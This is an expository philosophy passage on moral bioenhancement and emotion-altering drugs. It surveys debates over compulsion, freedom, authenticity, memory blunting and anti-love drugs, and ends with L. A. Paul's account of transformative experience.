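Smith has a moral reason to take the pill under more than one moral theory. Someone who judges acts by their consequences can count better motives as a good consequence, and someone who doesn't can still value self-improvement in its own right. Douglas also imagines Jones, who is in Smith's position but can weaken her bad emotions through reflection and effort. Jones seems to have a reason to do so, and the obvious explanations for this, such as concern for other people, apply equally to Smith. If nothing outweighs this reason, Smith may take the pill, and biomedical enhancement is not always wrong.

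Douglas's conclusion is narrow. He leaves open whether anyone should develop such drugs or permit their use, since people might use them to become more selfish. His fourth assumption also sets aside most of what would worry a doctor. None of the drugs researchers have tried is as precise as he assumes. Citalopram, for example, made volunteers willing to give up more money to spare themselves pain, as well as to spare a stranger.

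### Whether a pill is the wrong way to improve

The philosopher Michael Sandel argues that enhancement expresses too much desire to change oneself and too little acceptance of what one has been given. Douglas replies that people should not accept some traits in themselves, such as racism and a violent temper.

Other critics think that Smith should educate himself instead. Douglas grants that this might be better, but says Smith's choice is between taking the pill and not taking it. The merits of self-education count against the pill only if taking it would make him try less hard to improve himself in other ways. Douglas thinks it at least as likely that Smith would try harder, perhaps because he enjoyed acting on good motives, but only evidence about how people behave could settle this.

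The objection that the pill is unnatural depends on what "unnatural" means. If it means supernatural, the pill doesn't qualify, because scientists can study it. If it means unfamiliar, the pill may qualify, but that is a good reason to be careful about its effects, not an objection to the method itself. If it means artificial, the pill qualifies, but so does schooling. A critic who defined the word to cover the pill but not schools and hospitals would still have to explain why being unnatural in that sense is bad.

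Another worry is that being good makes others more likely to take advantage of you. Douglas examines this with the example of two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who agree to limit their catch so that the fish stocks in their bay can recover. Jim is selfish and can tell what kind of person Jack is. Douglas also imagines a second pair, Sally and Sam, with slightly different payoffs. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for Jim or Sam.

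| Other person's motives | Keeps to the limit | Overfishes | Selfish choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack's are bad, so he overfishes | 5 | 1 | Jim keeps to the limit |
| Jack's are good, so he keeps to the limit | 10 | 11 | Jim overfishes |
| Sally's are bad, so she overfishes | 1 | 5 | Sam overfishes |
| Sally's are good, so she keeps to the limit | 10 | 9 | Sam keeps to the limit |

Jim starts to cheat Jack if Jack becomes a better person, whereas Sam stops cheating if Sally does. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player cheats whatever the other player is like. Douglas concludes that Smith's improvement is unlikely to increase cheating overall, although he does not try to measure how common each situation is.

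### From permission to compulsion

Also in 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued for the much stronger claim that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement. They start from the premise that harming people is easier than helping them. A driver can kill several strangers in a minute but can rarely save that many. Technology widens the gap, they argue. A few states gained the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons in the middle of the twentieth century, and they warn that in this century perhaps millions of people will be able to do comparable harm with engineered diseases or other new technology. Drugs that made people cleverer could speed up the development of such technology and help the small minority who want to cause a catastrophe.

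They also blame ordinary people. In their view, human moral psychology developed in small groups, so people care most about those near them and about the near future, which makes it hard to deal with climate change or distant poverty. Moral education has not corrected this, so they want research into biomedical means of correcting it.

Persson and Savulescu then argued that if a safe and effective treatment existed, there would be strong reasons to make it obligatory, as education is. A voluntary programme would miss the people who most need better motives, because they are the least likely to ask for them. According to *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* (Budić, Galjak and Rakić, 2021), the two philosophers do not rule out imposing treatment without consent and think it would be most effective if imposed on children.

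Critics doubt that the world's largest problems come mainly from individual motives. A 2015 survey of 40 countries found that 78% of people supported their country signing a new treaty to cut emissions, which suggests that public indifference is not the main obstacle to climate action. Persson and Savulescu later argued more cautiously for using biomedical means alongside moral education and reforms of laws and institutions.

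The philosopher Vojin Rakić, a co-author of the 2021 paper, agrees with them that better reasoning alone won't make people good, because people often fail to do what they already believe is right. But he thinks moral bioenhancement should be voluntary. He and Milan Ćirković argue that compulsion would deprive people of freedom, which they regard as a key part of human existence. Rakić also accuses the defenders of compulsion of valuing survival at any cost.

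Rakić's proposal cannot do what Persson and Savulescu wanted, because someone planning a massacre will not volunteer. It would help people like James, who already want to behave better than they do.

### Harris on false beliefs and the freedom to fall

John Harris was a prominent defender of biomedical enhancement, so his 2011 attack on moral bioenhancement surprised people. He objects to any method that changes emotions directly, but not to a drug that reduces xenophobia by helping people reason better. Douglas answered three of his objections.

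Harris first doubts that such methods would work. He argues that racial aversion, unlike a fear of spiders, usually rests on false beliefs rather than a gut reaction, and that the obvious remedy for false beliefs is education. Douglas replies that a treatment can work without addressing the cause of a problem, as painkillers do. Therapists can also reduce a fear of spiders through gradual exposure, without correcting the patient's mistaken beliefs about spiders. He also cites research suggesting that automatic racial bias and racist stereotypes involve different brain systems and can occur separately.

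Each side seems to be right about a different person. James has already rejected the beliefs he grew up with, so education has little left to correct. But a drug that only calmed a committed racist's reactions would leave his opinions unchanged.

Harris's second objection is that goodness is worthless if a person could not have chosen otherwise. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Douglas accepts that a drug might reduce someone's freedom, for example by giving them an overpowering desire to donate to charity. But James's drug would remove an influence he is trying to resist, which seems to make him freer. Even when a drug does reduce freedom, the benefit may be worth it. Most people think it right to stop a murderer, although this limits the murderer's freedom to do evil.

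Douglas adds that people already manage their emotions directly, without drugs. A man who keeps cheating on his partners might stop going to the bars where he is tempted, or tell his friends he has given them up so that he would be embarrassed if they saw him there. This would not improve his reasoning, but few people would say he had done anything wrong.

### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson tested the value of freedom with a 2012 thought experiment about the God Machine, an immensely powerful computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and intentions. It leaves people alone almost all the time, even when they tell small lies. But when someone is about to commit a terrible act such as murder, it changes their intention, and they think they changed their own mind.

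People living with this machine could still choose between good and bad in nearly every part of life, and it would never affect someone who never intended anything terrible. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) argue against Harris that the machine would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the freedom it takes away. They also maintain that effective moral bioenhancement would depend on people's moral reasoning rather than replace it.

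The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry* (2014) that this overlooks another kind of freedom. On a view he takes from Philip Pettit, a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with their choices at will, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The God Machine could make everyone unfree in this sense, and so could any programme in which some people decide how to alter the motives of others. Sparrow also expects people would be more likely to use such technology for bad purposes than for good ones.

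This is a serious objection to compulsion. It applies much less to James, who decides for himself whether to take the drug and can refuse the next dose. It would apply to him if his employer made the drug a condition of his job.

### Moral decline, and who decides what is better

Harris's third objection is that attempts to improve people's motives might make them worse. The same emotions that cause wrongdoing are often necessary for a moral life. Too much love for one's own family leads to unfairness, but someone with none would be a bad parent. Envy can be spiteful, but it can also push a person to achieve something good. Even sympathy for victims, which helps a charity worker, can mislead a judge hearing a criminal case. So a helper would have to adjust emotions precisely for each person and situation, and Harris doubts that anyone will be able to.

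Douglas takes this more seriously than the other objections. He points out that most medical treatments are also imprecise, and that doctors respond by using them cautiously, not by abandoning them. But he acknowledges that brain stimulation has a disturbing history. In 1969 the physiologist José Delgado, who had stopped a charging bull by stimulating its brain through an implant, published a book on how brain stimulation might produce kinder and happier people. Within months other scientists were defending the technique as a way to control civil rights riots, and some later used it in attempts to "cure" homosexuality. Douglas thinks a careful historical study might show that attempts like these usually do harm, but he thinks Harris has not provided one.

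These episodes also show that it matters who decides what counts as better. Sparrow argues that calling a change in feelings or behaviour "moral enhancement" presupposes one contested account of morality. If making people friendlier were enough, alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana would be moral enhancers. For a Kantian, morality depends on acting for the right reasons, and a drug cannot supply reasons. Sparrow observes that reading Tolstoy may teach someone why they should judge others less harshly, whereas a pill only alters their feelings.

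Douglas focuses on counter-moral emotions to avoid this dispute, and in James's case this largely works, because he already has the reasons and his feelings get in the way. But the strategy works only where the main moral theories agree, so it offers little help with changes that thoughtful people disagree about, such as caring more about animals or less about one's country.

### Whether an easy improvement is worth less

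Even if a pill made people morally better, as its makers promised, the improvement might still seem a lesser achievement. Critics of enhancement in sport and study argue that people deserve credit for what they achieve through their own effort and ability, so a drug that replaces effort makes the achievement less valuable. Gordon, Cheung and colleagues ask in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (2025) whether the same is true of becoming a better person.

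They imagine two women, Alison and Beth, who both lose their temper easily, hold grudges, and cheat on their taxes and partners. Alison spends years reading, reflecting and practising until she is patient, honest and loyal. Beth can't be bothered and takes a pill that immediately gives her the same character, just as deep and lasting. Many people feel that Alison has done something more admirable. In a 2024 study by Lucas, Douglas and Faber, people gave less praise for good actions to someone who had improved through technology than to someone who had done so through self-education. The difference seemed to come mainly from the lack of effort, not from a dislike of technology.

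Gordon and colleagues accept that the objection probably works against Beth's pill. But that does not mean Beth should refuse it. If Alison mistreats people during the years she takes to improve, those people might reasonably have preferred her to take the pill, since being worthy of praise mainly benefits Alison.

They also argue that Beth's pill is a misleading example. They distinguish a determinative enhancer, which produces the improvement by itself, from an adjunctive one, which helps people improve through their own reflection and effort. Someone who read Tolstoy while taking a drug that made the moral lessons more vivid would still have to understand the book. Besides drugs, Gordon and colleagues discuss virtual reality that lets people experience another person's situation, and a proposed "Socratic" AI that would help people improve by questioning their moral reasoning. With aids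 like these, a person still makes an effort, so the achievement remains theirs.

The distinction is not always clear, because a drug that directly reduces anger may also give a person time to think before acting. Gordon and colleagues reply that such a person might deserve no credit for being calmer, but could deserve credit for whatever they then learned by thinking. The same would apply to James.

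### Psychedelics as an aid to moral learning

In *Psychedelic Moral Enhancement*, Earp (2018) thinks the debate has been stuck between two kinds of proposal. The radical ones are interesting but probably impossible or unwise, and the sensible ones are hard to distinguish from ordinary moral education or from drugs that improve thinking. He suggests that psychedelics, which some societies have long used in spiritual practices, might offer something in between. He imagines adults choosing to take them as part of a considered effort to improve themselves, with preparation and later reflection.

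Streicher, Register and colleagues (2025), in *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, describe Earp's three conditions for a moral bioenhancer. It must really be biomedical. It should not work by turning a single emotion up or down, because more empathy or less aggression is not always good. And its benefits should carry over into many situations without just being better reasoning. Psychedelics might qualify if they loosen fixed habits of thought and help people take moral insights to heart. In one study of psilocybin for quitting smoking, participants described vivid insights into their identity and their reasons for smoking. These reports are encouraging, but people can also feel they have had an insight when they are mistaken.

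Tang (2025), in *Psychedelics for Moral Bioenhancement in Healthy Individuals*, argues that giving psychedelics to healthy people to improve them morally would violate the medical principle of doing no harm. Psilocybin occasionally causes terror, confusion or psychosis, and some users later have persistent visual disturbances. Someone with severe depression may reasonably accept these risks for relief, but a healthy person seeking moral improvement has no illness to relieve.

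Tang also finds little evidence of any moral benefit. In one experiment, a dose of psilocybin increased emotional empathy in 32 volunteers but did not change the answers of the 24 who were also given moral dilemmas. In another, MDMA (ecstasy) made 30 volunteers feel closer to others and more trusting but did not affect their moral judgements. Tang would want a drug that does not cause hallucinations, and an agreed way to measure moral improvement, before anyone used psychedelics for moral enhancement.

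These experiments do not really test Earp's proposal, because the volunteers took a drug and answered questions without a programme of moral learning for the drug to assist. Moral dilemmas may also be a poor measure of whether someone has become more patient or honest, as Tang partly concedes. Still, the people making the proposal have to show that it works. The risk of harm matters too, although adults are free to accept some risks without any medical benefit, as they do with cosmetic surgery. A helper would have particular reason to be careful because psychedelics can make people suggestible. Someone who wants help finding their own values might adopt the helper's instead, and an unscrupulous therapist or spiritual leader could exploit that suggestibility.

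Streicher and colleagues planned a systematic search for ethical arguments for and against adults voluntarily using psychedelics to become morally better. Their January 2025 paper is a protocol, so it describes the planned method and contains no findings. They intended to search more than a dozen databases, have two reviewers assess each source independently, and look for gaps in the reasoning and selective use of scientific evidence. They did not aim to decide which side was right.

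### Whether people want to be morally better

Few people seem eager for moral bioenhancement. In 2008 Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked healthy young people which of nineteen traits they would be willing to enhance with a drug. Participants were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness. In general, the more fundamental people thought a trait was to who they were, the less willing they were to enhance it. People were more interested in a drug when an advertising slogan presented it as enabling them instead of changing them.

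The reluctance may not be only about drugs. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked people how much they wanted to change various traits in themselves, and asked others who knew them well how much they wanted to see those traits change. Both groups cared less about changing moral traits, such as honesty and fairness, than traits such as anxiety and productiveness. This fits the PEACH trial, in which the most popular goals were to be less anxious, better organised and more outgoing.

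Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally*, examined how much the method matters. They analysed answers from 293 people in the United States who read about a 13-year-old bullying another child at school. The bully could join a four-week programme to increase empathy. Some people read that this involved a daily pill based on the hormone oxytocin, and others that it involved a daily video game. The story described the two programmes as equally safe and effective. People then rated several proposals from 0 to 100, and the video game was always more popular.

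| Proposal | Video game's lead over the pill, in points |
|---|---|
| The bully takes part | 42 |
| The school requires the bully to take part | 45 |
| Children at risk of becoming bullies must take part | 27 |
| All children must take part | 43 |
| Everyone in society must take part | 31 |
| The respondent takes part | 39 |

Many people doubted that the pill was as safe as the story claimed. Others said that children should not take drugs for bad behaviour, or that a pill would treat the symptom but not the cause. Specker and colleagues conclude that people want a bully to learn why bullying is wrong, not just to stop. People were also more willing to make the pill compulsory for someone else's child than for their own.

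Many people who dislike giving a drug to a child might accept an adult's decision to take one. But Budić and colleagues found a similar preference for methods without drugs among 337 people in Serbia, most of them women and many highly educated. The method and the threat of changing one's identity explained more of the differences in answers than freedom did, although philosophers have written far more about freedom.

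### One person's request

Many objections to moral bioenhancement are to governments or other authorities imposing it, so fewer apply to an adult who freely asks for it. The case for helping James does not depend on whether enhancement could help solve climate change, and he can decide for himself whether a less biased mind is worth having without the satisfaction of earning it. The remaining questions are mostly practical. He needs to know whether the drug works, what else it does, and whether he could stop taking it. No existing drug comes close to meeting Douglas's assumptions, so the case for letting Smith take his pill does not show that James should take propranolol.

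James's case is also unusually easy because his bias is wrong by his present values, presumably by his later values, and by any plausible moral theory. The woman who thinks she owes nothing to strangers, but wants to become someone who disagrees, is harder to judge. The change would probably be good according to most moral theories, but they differ on how much she should end up caring, and her present values do not support the change. Giang's case is harder still because a taste for jokes is not morally better or worse than a taste for serious books, so Douglas's definition cannot settle whether Gail has done him any good.

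People can also be wrong about what would make them better. Douglas mentions the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, who believed that morality required the extermination of the Jews and so might have seen suppressing sympathy for them as a moral improvement. If such a man freely asked for a drug to dull his pity, a helper should refuse, and would then be judging the change by a moral standard that the man does not share.

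## Requests to feel less, and whether the changed person is still oneself

A helper should refuse to dull the pity of a man like Himmler, but many people have better reasons for wanting to feel less. A woman may still love a husband who beats her. A driver who killed a cyclist may relive the collision every night. A grief counsellor may absorb so much of her clients' sorrow that she can no longer do her job. None of them is asking to become morally better, and an onlooker might even suspect that they are asking to become worse, because people usually admire love, guilt and sympathy.

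### Diminishment as enhancement

Most writing on the ethics of enhancement concerns drugs that might increase memory, attention or wakefulness. In *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?*, Earp, Sandberg and colleagues (2014) argue that having less of a capacity can also improve a life. Under their "welfarist" definition, an enhancement is any change in someone's biology or psychology that raises their chances of leading a good life in their circumstances. This is wider than the standard definition because it also covers the treatment of illness.

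Earp and colleagues use "diminishment" to mean weakening a capacity itself, not just a process in the brain. Ritalin, for instance, blocks the removal of certain chemical messengers, but people take it to concentrate better, so it does not diminish their concentration. Concert musicians who take beta-blockers such as propranolol do weaken a capacity, because the drugs dampen an ordinary stress reaction. This can help them even if their stage fright is not an illness. Earp and colleagues think the best range for most traits depends on the person's situation, so a normal amount of fear or hunger can be too much.

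A musician's wish to play well is the same before and after she takes the pill, so she can easily say whether it helped. The welfarist definition gives less guidance when a drug would change what someone regards as a good life. A woman in love with a violent man may think a good life includes him, but she would probably disagree after a drug ended her love. Most people would side with her later opinion because her safety is at stake, but they would find it harder to choose if the man were dull rather than violent.

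### Drugs to end a harmful attachment

Brian Earp, Julian Savulescu and their colleagues have argued in a series of papers, including *The Medicalization of Love*, that drugs to strengthen or weaken love could be justified for some people. In 2013 they wrote that a drug to end love would be easiest to defend when the love is clearly harmful and has to end somehow, the person wants the drug, it would help them follow their considered goals against their immediate feelings, and they may be unable to overcome those feelings without it.

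No love pill exists. *Refuting Six Misconceptions about Romantic Love* reports that scientists have only begun to work out which hormones and chemical messengers matter in different kinds of love, and that a safe and effective pill is not close. The nearest thing to a test is a trial on the pain of betrayal that Lonergan and colleagues published in 2022. Participants recalled a partner's betrayal after taking propranolol, but they all knew they were taking the drug, so any improvement may be partly due to hope.

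Long (2025), in *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy*, imagines a pill that removes love for one particular person. He considers people who have decided to leave a partner but expect to weaken, and want to prevent that. Their wish to go back is a case of what Aristotle called *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgement. Critics say that feelings produced by a drug are inauthentic, or not really the person's own. Long replies that the wish to leave and the wish to go back both already belong to the person, and the pill only strengthens the considered one. A similar pill would help Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants to be free of his craving, in the same way.

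Long's reply depends on knowing which wish is the considered one. He imagines Brett, whose generally happy relationship with Tiffany is shaken when she does something serious but forgivable. Brett leaves in a temper and takes the pill so that he won't relent. On calm reflection he would have judged it better to stay, but the pill preserves his worse decision by removing the longing that might have made him reconsider. Long admits that outsiders can't easily tell someone like Brett from someone escaping a bad relationship, and tentatively suggests making such drugs prescription-only, perhaps with counselling.

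Many people share the worry about authenticity, but it seems to depend on how they picture the drug. In a study by Lantian and colleagues, people thought it less acceptable to create love with a completely reliable pill than with psychological therapy, partly because the resulting love seemed less authentic. *Moral Attitudes Toward Pharmacologically Assisted Couples Therapy* (Buyukbabani, Earp and colleagues, 2024) described more realistic uses, such as couples therapy assisted by MDMA, and people rated both the drug and the love much more favourably. Both studies concerned drugs that foster love, and people might have different views of drugs that end it.

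### Blunting the memory of a wrong

Strong emotion releases stress hormones, which act on a part of the brain called the amygdala and make memories more vivid and lasting. Propranolol blocks some of this effect. Larry Cahill and colleagues showed volunteers a series of slides with either a dull story or a tragic one. Two weeks later, volunteers who had taken a placebo remembered the tragic story in much more detail than the dull one. Those who had taken propranolol had found the tragic story just as sad at the time, but remembered it no better than the dull one.

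Roger Pitman and colleagues then tried propranolol on emergency patients, mostly people hurt in car accidents, starting within six hours of the event and continuing for ten days. After a month, those on propranolol had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, in which people keep reliving a terrible event, than those on a placebo. After three months the two groups had similar symptoms, though the propranolol group still reacted less strongly to reminders of the event. Later trials have mostly failed to show that propranolol given soon after an injury prevents the disorder.

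The early results alarmed the U.S. President's Council on Bioethics, whose report *Beyond Therapy* (2003) contains the best-known case against using drugs to blunt painful memories. It describes someone who sees a shocking murder and immediately takes propranolol to avoid being haunted by it. The witness later remembers the murder without pain, and may come to think that it wasn't so terrible. The Council feared that people who blunted their memories would misjudge the events and lose part of who they are, since a person's identity includes what they have suffered. It also pointed out that people would have to take the drug before anyone could know whether they would have recovered without it.

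This argument is weaker for victims than the Council supposed. The Council described good remembering as remembering "at the right pitch", with neither too much emotion nor too little. But by its own account, trauma can flood the brain with stress hormones and make a memory far more intrusive than normal, and each reliving may strengthen it further. A victim with such a memory already remembers at the wrong pitch, and a drug might bring the memory closer to the right one. The Council was also guessing that a calmer witness would stop thinking murder terrible. Historians can describe massacres without distress and still condemn them. In 2006 the law professor Adam Kolber argued that concerns like the Council's do not justify broad restrictions on memory dampening.

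The Council saw a strong case for relieving people who are overwhelmed by their memories, and did not think anyone should force survivors of atrocities to keep suffering so that others would remember.

Its argument is stronger for people who have done wrong. Shakespeare's Macbeth asks a doctor for a drug to relieve Lady Macbeth of her guilt, and the Council observes that the cure would leave her a murderess without a conscience. Guilt can move a person to confess, apologise and make amends. If she had taken the drug before the murder, it would also have removed something that might have stopped her. The driver who killed a cyclist is a less clear case. Some of his distress is appropriate if he was drunk, but if the cyclist swerved in front of him, he may be blaming himself for something he could not have prevented.

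### Caring less about other people's pain

Earp and colleagues also discuss people who have too much empathy. The neuroscientist Simon Baron-Cohen has suggested that a very empathetic person may neglect their own basic needs to attend to other people's feelings. Counsellors who work with grief and trauma sometimes develop "empathy fatigue", a physical and emotional exhaustion that stops them doing their job. Caring a little less might let them help more people.

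Paracetamol, a common painkiller, may reduce empathy slightly. In 2016 Dominik Mischkowski and colleagues gave volunteers either 1,000 milligrams of the drug or a placebo and asked them to read about people in pain. Those who had taken paracetamol judged the pain to be less severe and felt less distressed by it. An exhausted counsellor would welcome the lower distress, but the poorer judgement of pain would make her worse at her work.

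The counsellor needs to feel less of her clients' pain without caring less about what happens to them. This may be possible without a drug. Olga Klimecki and colleagues reported in 2014 that training people to share others' suffering made them feel worse, and that then training the same people in compassion, or warm concern for the sufferer, improved their mood. Earp and colleagues argue that changing a person's circumstances is often better than changing the person. If the counsellor had half as many clients, she might not need to change.

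If her distress lessens but her concern does not, she can judge the result by the values she already has. If her concern lessens too, she may not notice anything wrong, because she would no longer mind. Her clients or colleagues might notice before she does.

### Elliott, DeGrazia and Kramer on the true self

In *Listening to Prozac*, Kramer describes a patient he calls Tess, who changed greatly on the drug and also came to feel less. She had brought up nine younger siblings, and as an adult she still watched guiltily over her depressed mother. On Prozac she moved farther from her mother than she had ever lived, lost some old friends, and stopped pining for a married man. She described the change as a "loss of seriousness" and was glad of it. Kramer remarked that her guilty vigilance could count as a virtue the drug had helped erode.

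Tess stopped taking Prozac after about nine months and stayed well. Some eight months later she told Kramer, "I'm not myself," and asked to go back on it. He did not think she was clearly ill, but he wrote the prescription.

The bioethicist Carl Elliott finds such requests troubling. In *Happiness and Sadness*, his evidence to the President's Council, Elliott (2002) borrowed an example from the novelist Walker Percy. Two men with good jobs and relationships live in the same comfortable American suburb, but one feels at home there and the other feels homeless. The first man would score better on a psychiatrist's questionnaire. Elliott thinks the second may be responding correctly to an empty way of life, and that a drug could cut him off from that insight. In his view, some situations call for alienation, and some people ought to feel guilty or ashamed.

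David DeGrazia argued in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000) that people can change themselves and still be true to themselves, because they partly create who they are. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) explains that, for DeGrazia, a project of self-change is authentic if it is honest and autonomous. It is autonomous if the person chooses it because they prefer it, identifies with that preference, and came to identify with it mainly through influences that they would not reject as alien after careful reflection. On this account, if Percy's homeless man does not regard his alienation as part of himself, he can take a drug to get rid of it and still be true to himself.

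Erler (2014), in *Authenticity*, describes the two positions as self-discovery and self-creation. In the first view, everyone has a true self, including traits they may not approve of, and should express or preserve it. In the second, people are true to themselves when they live by their deepest values. Neither side needs to claim that a drug replaces one human being with another. Tess on Prozac was still the woman who had raised her siblings, however much her character had changed.

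In his evidence to the Council, *Happiness and Sadness*, Kramer (2002) also challenged Elliott by pointing out that psychotherapists have long helped melancholy people become more cheerful, and that almost nobody objects to this. Anyone who objects only to the pill must therefore explain what is wrong with using a pill. Elliott could answer that a therapist who talked a man out of a fitting sense of emptiness would also be doing him a disservice. His worry is about whether a feeling fits a person's situation, and he can raise it without claiming that the feeling belongs to a true self. Huang (2015) likewise suggests that Elliott could give up his argument about identity.

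### Someone who feels authentic only because of the change

Tess's remark seems to support both sides. On the self-discovery view, perhaps Prozac uncovered a confident woman whom hardship had buried. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks drugs can reveal a person's true self in this way. But Tess believed she had been depressed all her life, so there was no earlier, healthy Tess to compare with the new one. Prozac might equally have created the confident woman, and she would have felt just as much herself. Elliott (2011), in *Enhancement Technologies and the Modern Self*, adds that people say they have become themselves after changes as varied as cosmetic surgery and the amputation of healthy limbs. He concludes that such talk expresses a moral ideal rather than literally describing what a drug does. He also accepts that selves are made as well as discovered.

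DeGrazia's account seems to give an easier answer, since Tess approves of the change, but the drug may have produced her approval along with her confidence. *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?* discusses a woman called Kelly, whose altered self accepts the alteration. A critic can say that her new self is inauthentic, so its approval counts for nothing. DeGrazia would ask whether Kelly, on careful reflection, would reject the drug's influence, but the changed Kelly would be the one reflecting. The philosophers Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope make a related objection, that being told to reflect carefully is little help to someone who doubts which of their desires are really theirs.

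Pugh and colleagues try to escape the circle by looking at a person's values over time. On their view, a change is authentic if it makes sense in light of values the person already held and keeps throughout. Scrooge can authentically become generous because he already dreaded dying alone and despised. They worry most about interventions that alter the values by which the patient judges the intervention. They describe a 70-year-old man whose brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease caused sexual urges he could not control and did not want. He could still weigh this harm against the relief of his symptoms. But a patient made apathetic by stimulation might choose to continue only because he no longer cared, so doctors should give his preference less weight, especially if he says something different when the stimulation is off.

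By this test, Tess's second request is stronger than her first. When she first took Prozac, she had agreed to treatment for depression. She could not have imagined the person she would become, and the philosopher L. A. Paul would require her to be able to do so for the choice to be authentic. When she asked to go back on the drug, she had been off it for eight months and had lived in both states. She still cared about her mother and wanted to do well in her demanding job. The judgment in favour of the drug therefore did not come only from her medicated self, although remembering that she had felt better may have biased her.

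The test doesn't always give an answer. Some people with anorexia feel that they have two selves, one that wants to be thin and one that wants to be well, and each may have a consistent set of values. Pugh and colleagues admit they have no easy solution. They reject the suggestion that the self with the more widely shared values must be the true one, because doctors could then override a patient's values while claiming to respect them.

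### The spouse and the victim

Authenticity can help decide whether a request is the person's own, and so whether others should try to prevent the change. A helper can ask whether anyone has pressed for the change, whether it fits with what the person has long cared about, and whether they would still ask for it when calmer. Erler thinks self-creation is the better guide to what the law should allow, while self-discovery is the better guide to how to live. A friend could therefore urge Percy's homeless man to take his unease seriously without having any right to keep the pills from him.

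But an authentic choice can be bad for the person who makes it, and it can wrong someone else. Elliott mentions the painter Paul Gauguin, who left his wife and children to paint in Tahiti. Being true to himself did not release him from what he owed them. A man who takes a pill to stop loving his wife may be following his deepest values, and she may still have a complaint. She has no right to make him love her, but she can expect him to be honest about what he has done and to look after their children. If he took the pill secretly and went on pretending to love her, he would fail DeGrazia's requirement of honesty. A violent husband whose wife took a pill to stop loving him has no such claim on her.

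Victims have an interest in what wrongdoers feel and in what they themselves remember. The President's Council warned that an attacker might want his victim to take a memory-blunting drug so that she would feel less wronged. A helper should therefore find out whether someone else wants the change before agreeing to it. When a wrongdoer asks to feel less, the helper might first consider what he still owes. *'Drugs That Make You Feel Bad'?* examines the reverse case, in which an offender chooses a drug that helps him feel remorse. On a self-creation view, his remorse could be authentic, but by the same reasoning another offender's relief from remorse could be too. The dead cyclist's family would care a great deal whether the driver felt remorse or relief. They might reasonably want him to tell them what happened, and to face court if he was at fault, before anyone helps him feel less. It is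 much less clear that they could reasonably want him to have nightmares for the rest of his life.

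## Why a person cannot fully foresee a change in what they care about

Tess could not have imagined the woman she became on Prozac. L. A. Paul thinks many of life's largest decisions are like hers, including whether to have a child, emigrate or join the army. Paul argues that people can't make these decisions rationally by their usual method of imagining each future and picking the one they would like best.

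### The vampire and the prospective parent

Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines that Dracula offers someone a single chance to become a vampire permanently. Friends who accepted say they love their new lives, and one says that nobody can understand the value of being a vampire without becoming one. The person could learn everything a human can know about vampires and still not know what being one is like. The person also can't be sure how far to trust the friends, because the bite may have changed what they want.

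Having a first child presents the same difficulty, as Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*. Her argument runs as follows:

1. A person who chooses rationally estimates how valuable and how probable each outcome is, and picks an option with the highest expected utility. The estimates can be rough.
2. People who decide whether to have a child are usually trying to estimate what it would be like for them to live as a parent, or without children.
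3. Some experiences are of a wholly new kind, and people can't know what these are like until they have them.
4. Having a first child is such an experience.
5. Someone who does not know what an experience is like cannot estimate its value to them.
6. So a childless person who decides in the usual way cannot rationally choose to have a child, and cannot rationally choose to remain childless either.

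Paul supports the claim about new kinds of experience with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows everything that science can teach about colour, but she learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves the room and sees something red. Paul adds that before leaving, Mary can't tell whether red will thrill or terrify her, or how strongly. Paul thinks a childless person is in the same position, because seeing and holding one's own newborn is unlike looking after a niece, and because parents of both sexes go through hormonal changes that babysitters don't. A childless person could guess the value of parenthood correctly only by luck.

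Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know how probable the outcomes are. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can compare the worst each dish might be and order the plain steak, while an adventurous one can compare the best. But both rules require knowing how good or bad each outcome would be, so they can't help someone choosing between marmalade and Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, who has never tasted anything like Vegemite. According to Paul, listing "delicious" and "disgusting" as the possible outcomes doesn't help, because the person would have to know how delicious or how disgusting the Vegemite would be.

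Paul's conclusion applies to only one way of deciding whether to have a child. People can rationally have a child because they need an heir or more help on the farm. But she doubts that such reasons are enough for most people today, since the value of living with the child could be high or low enough to outweigh everything else.

### Not knowing the value, and changing the valuer

A transformative experience both teaches a person something and changes their core preferences or their sense of who they are. Paul calls the first an "epistemic transformation" and the second a "personal transformation", and either can happen without the other.

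| Example | Does the person know what it will be like? | Will their core preferences change? |
|---|---|---|
| A first taste of Vegemite | No | No |
| Adopting a child, for someone who knows exactly how their priorities will shift | Yes | Yes |
| Becoming a vampire | No | Yes |

The adoption example simplifies one from Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*. He imagines someone who values time with friends more than time with family, and who knows that adopting a child would reverse this. Their present values favour not adopting, but if they do adopt, their later values will favour having done so. This person has all the relevant information and still doesn't know whether to adopt. The Vegemite taster, by contrast, only lacks information, which they could get by tasting Vegemite.

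Someone considering Dracula's offer doesn't know what a vampire's life is like or what they would care about while living it. Giang has a mild version of both problems.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul thinks people can still choose rationally if they base the choice on whether they want to discover what a new life is like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she suggested that a person can value this discovery whether or not the new life turns out well. She develops the idea in *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), a response to other philosophers. There she says that someone who chooses parenthood for this reason wants to find out who they will become. Someone who refuses is choosing to keep their present life, and doesn't have to pretend to know what they are missing. On this view, a childless person who would have been happier as a parent has not necessarily made a mistake. Paul also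 thinks we can hold people responsible for such choices without blaming them for failing to foresee how they would turn out.

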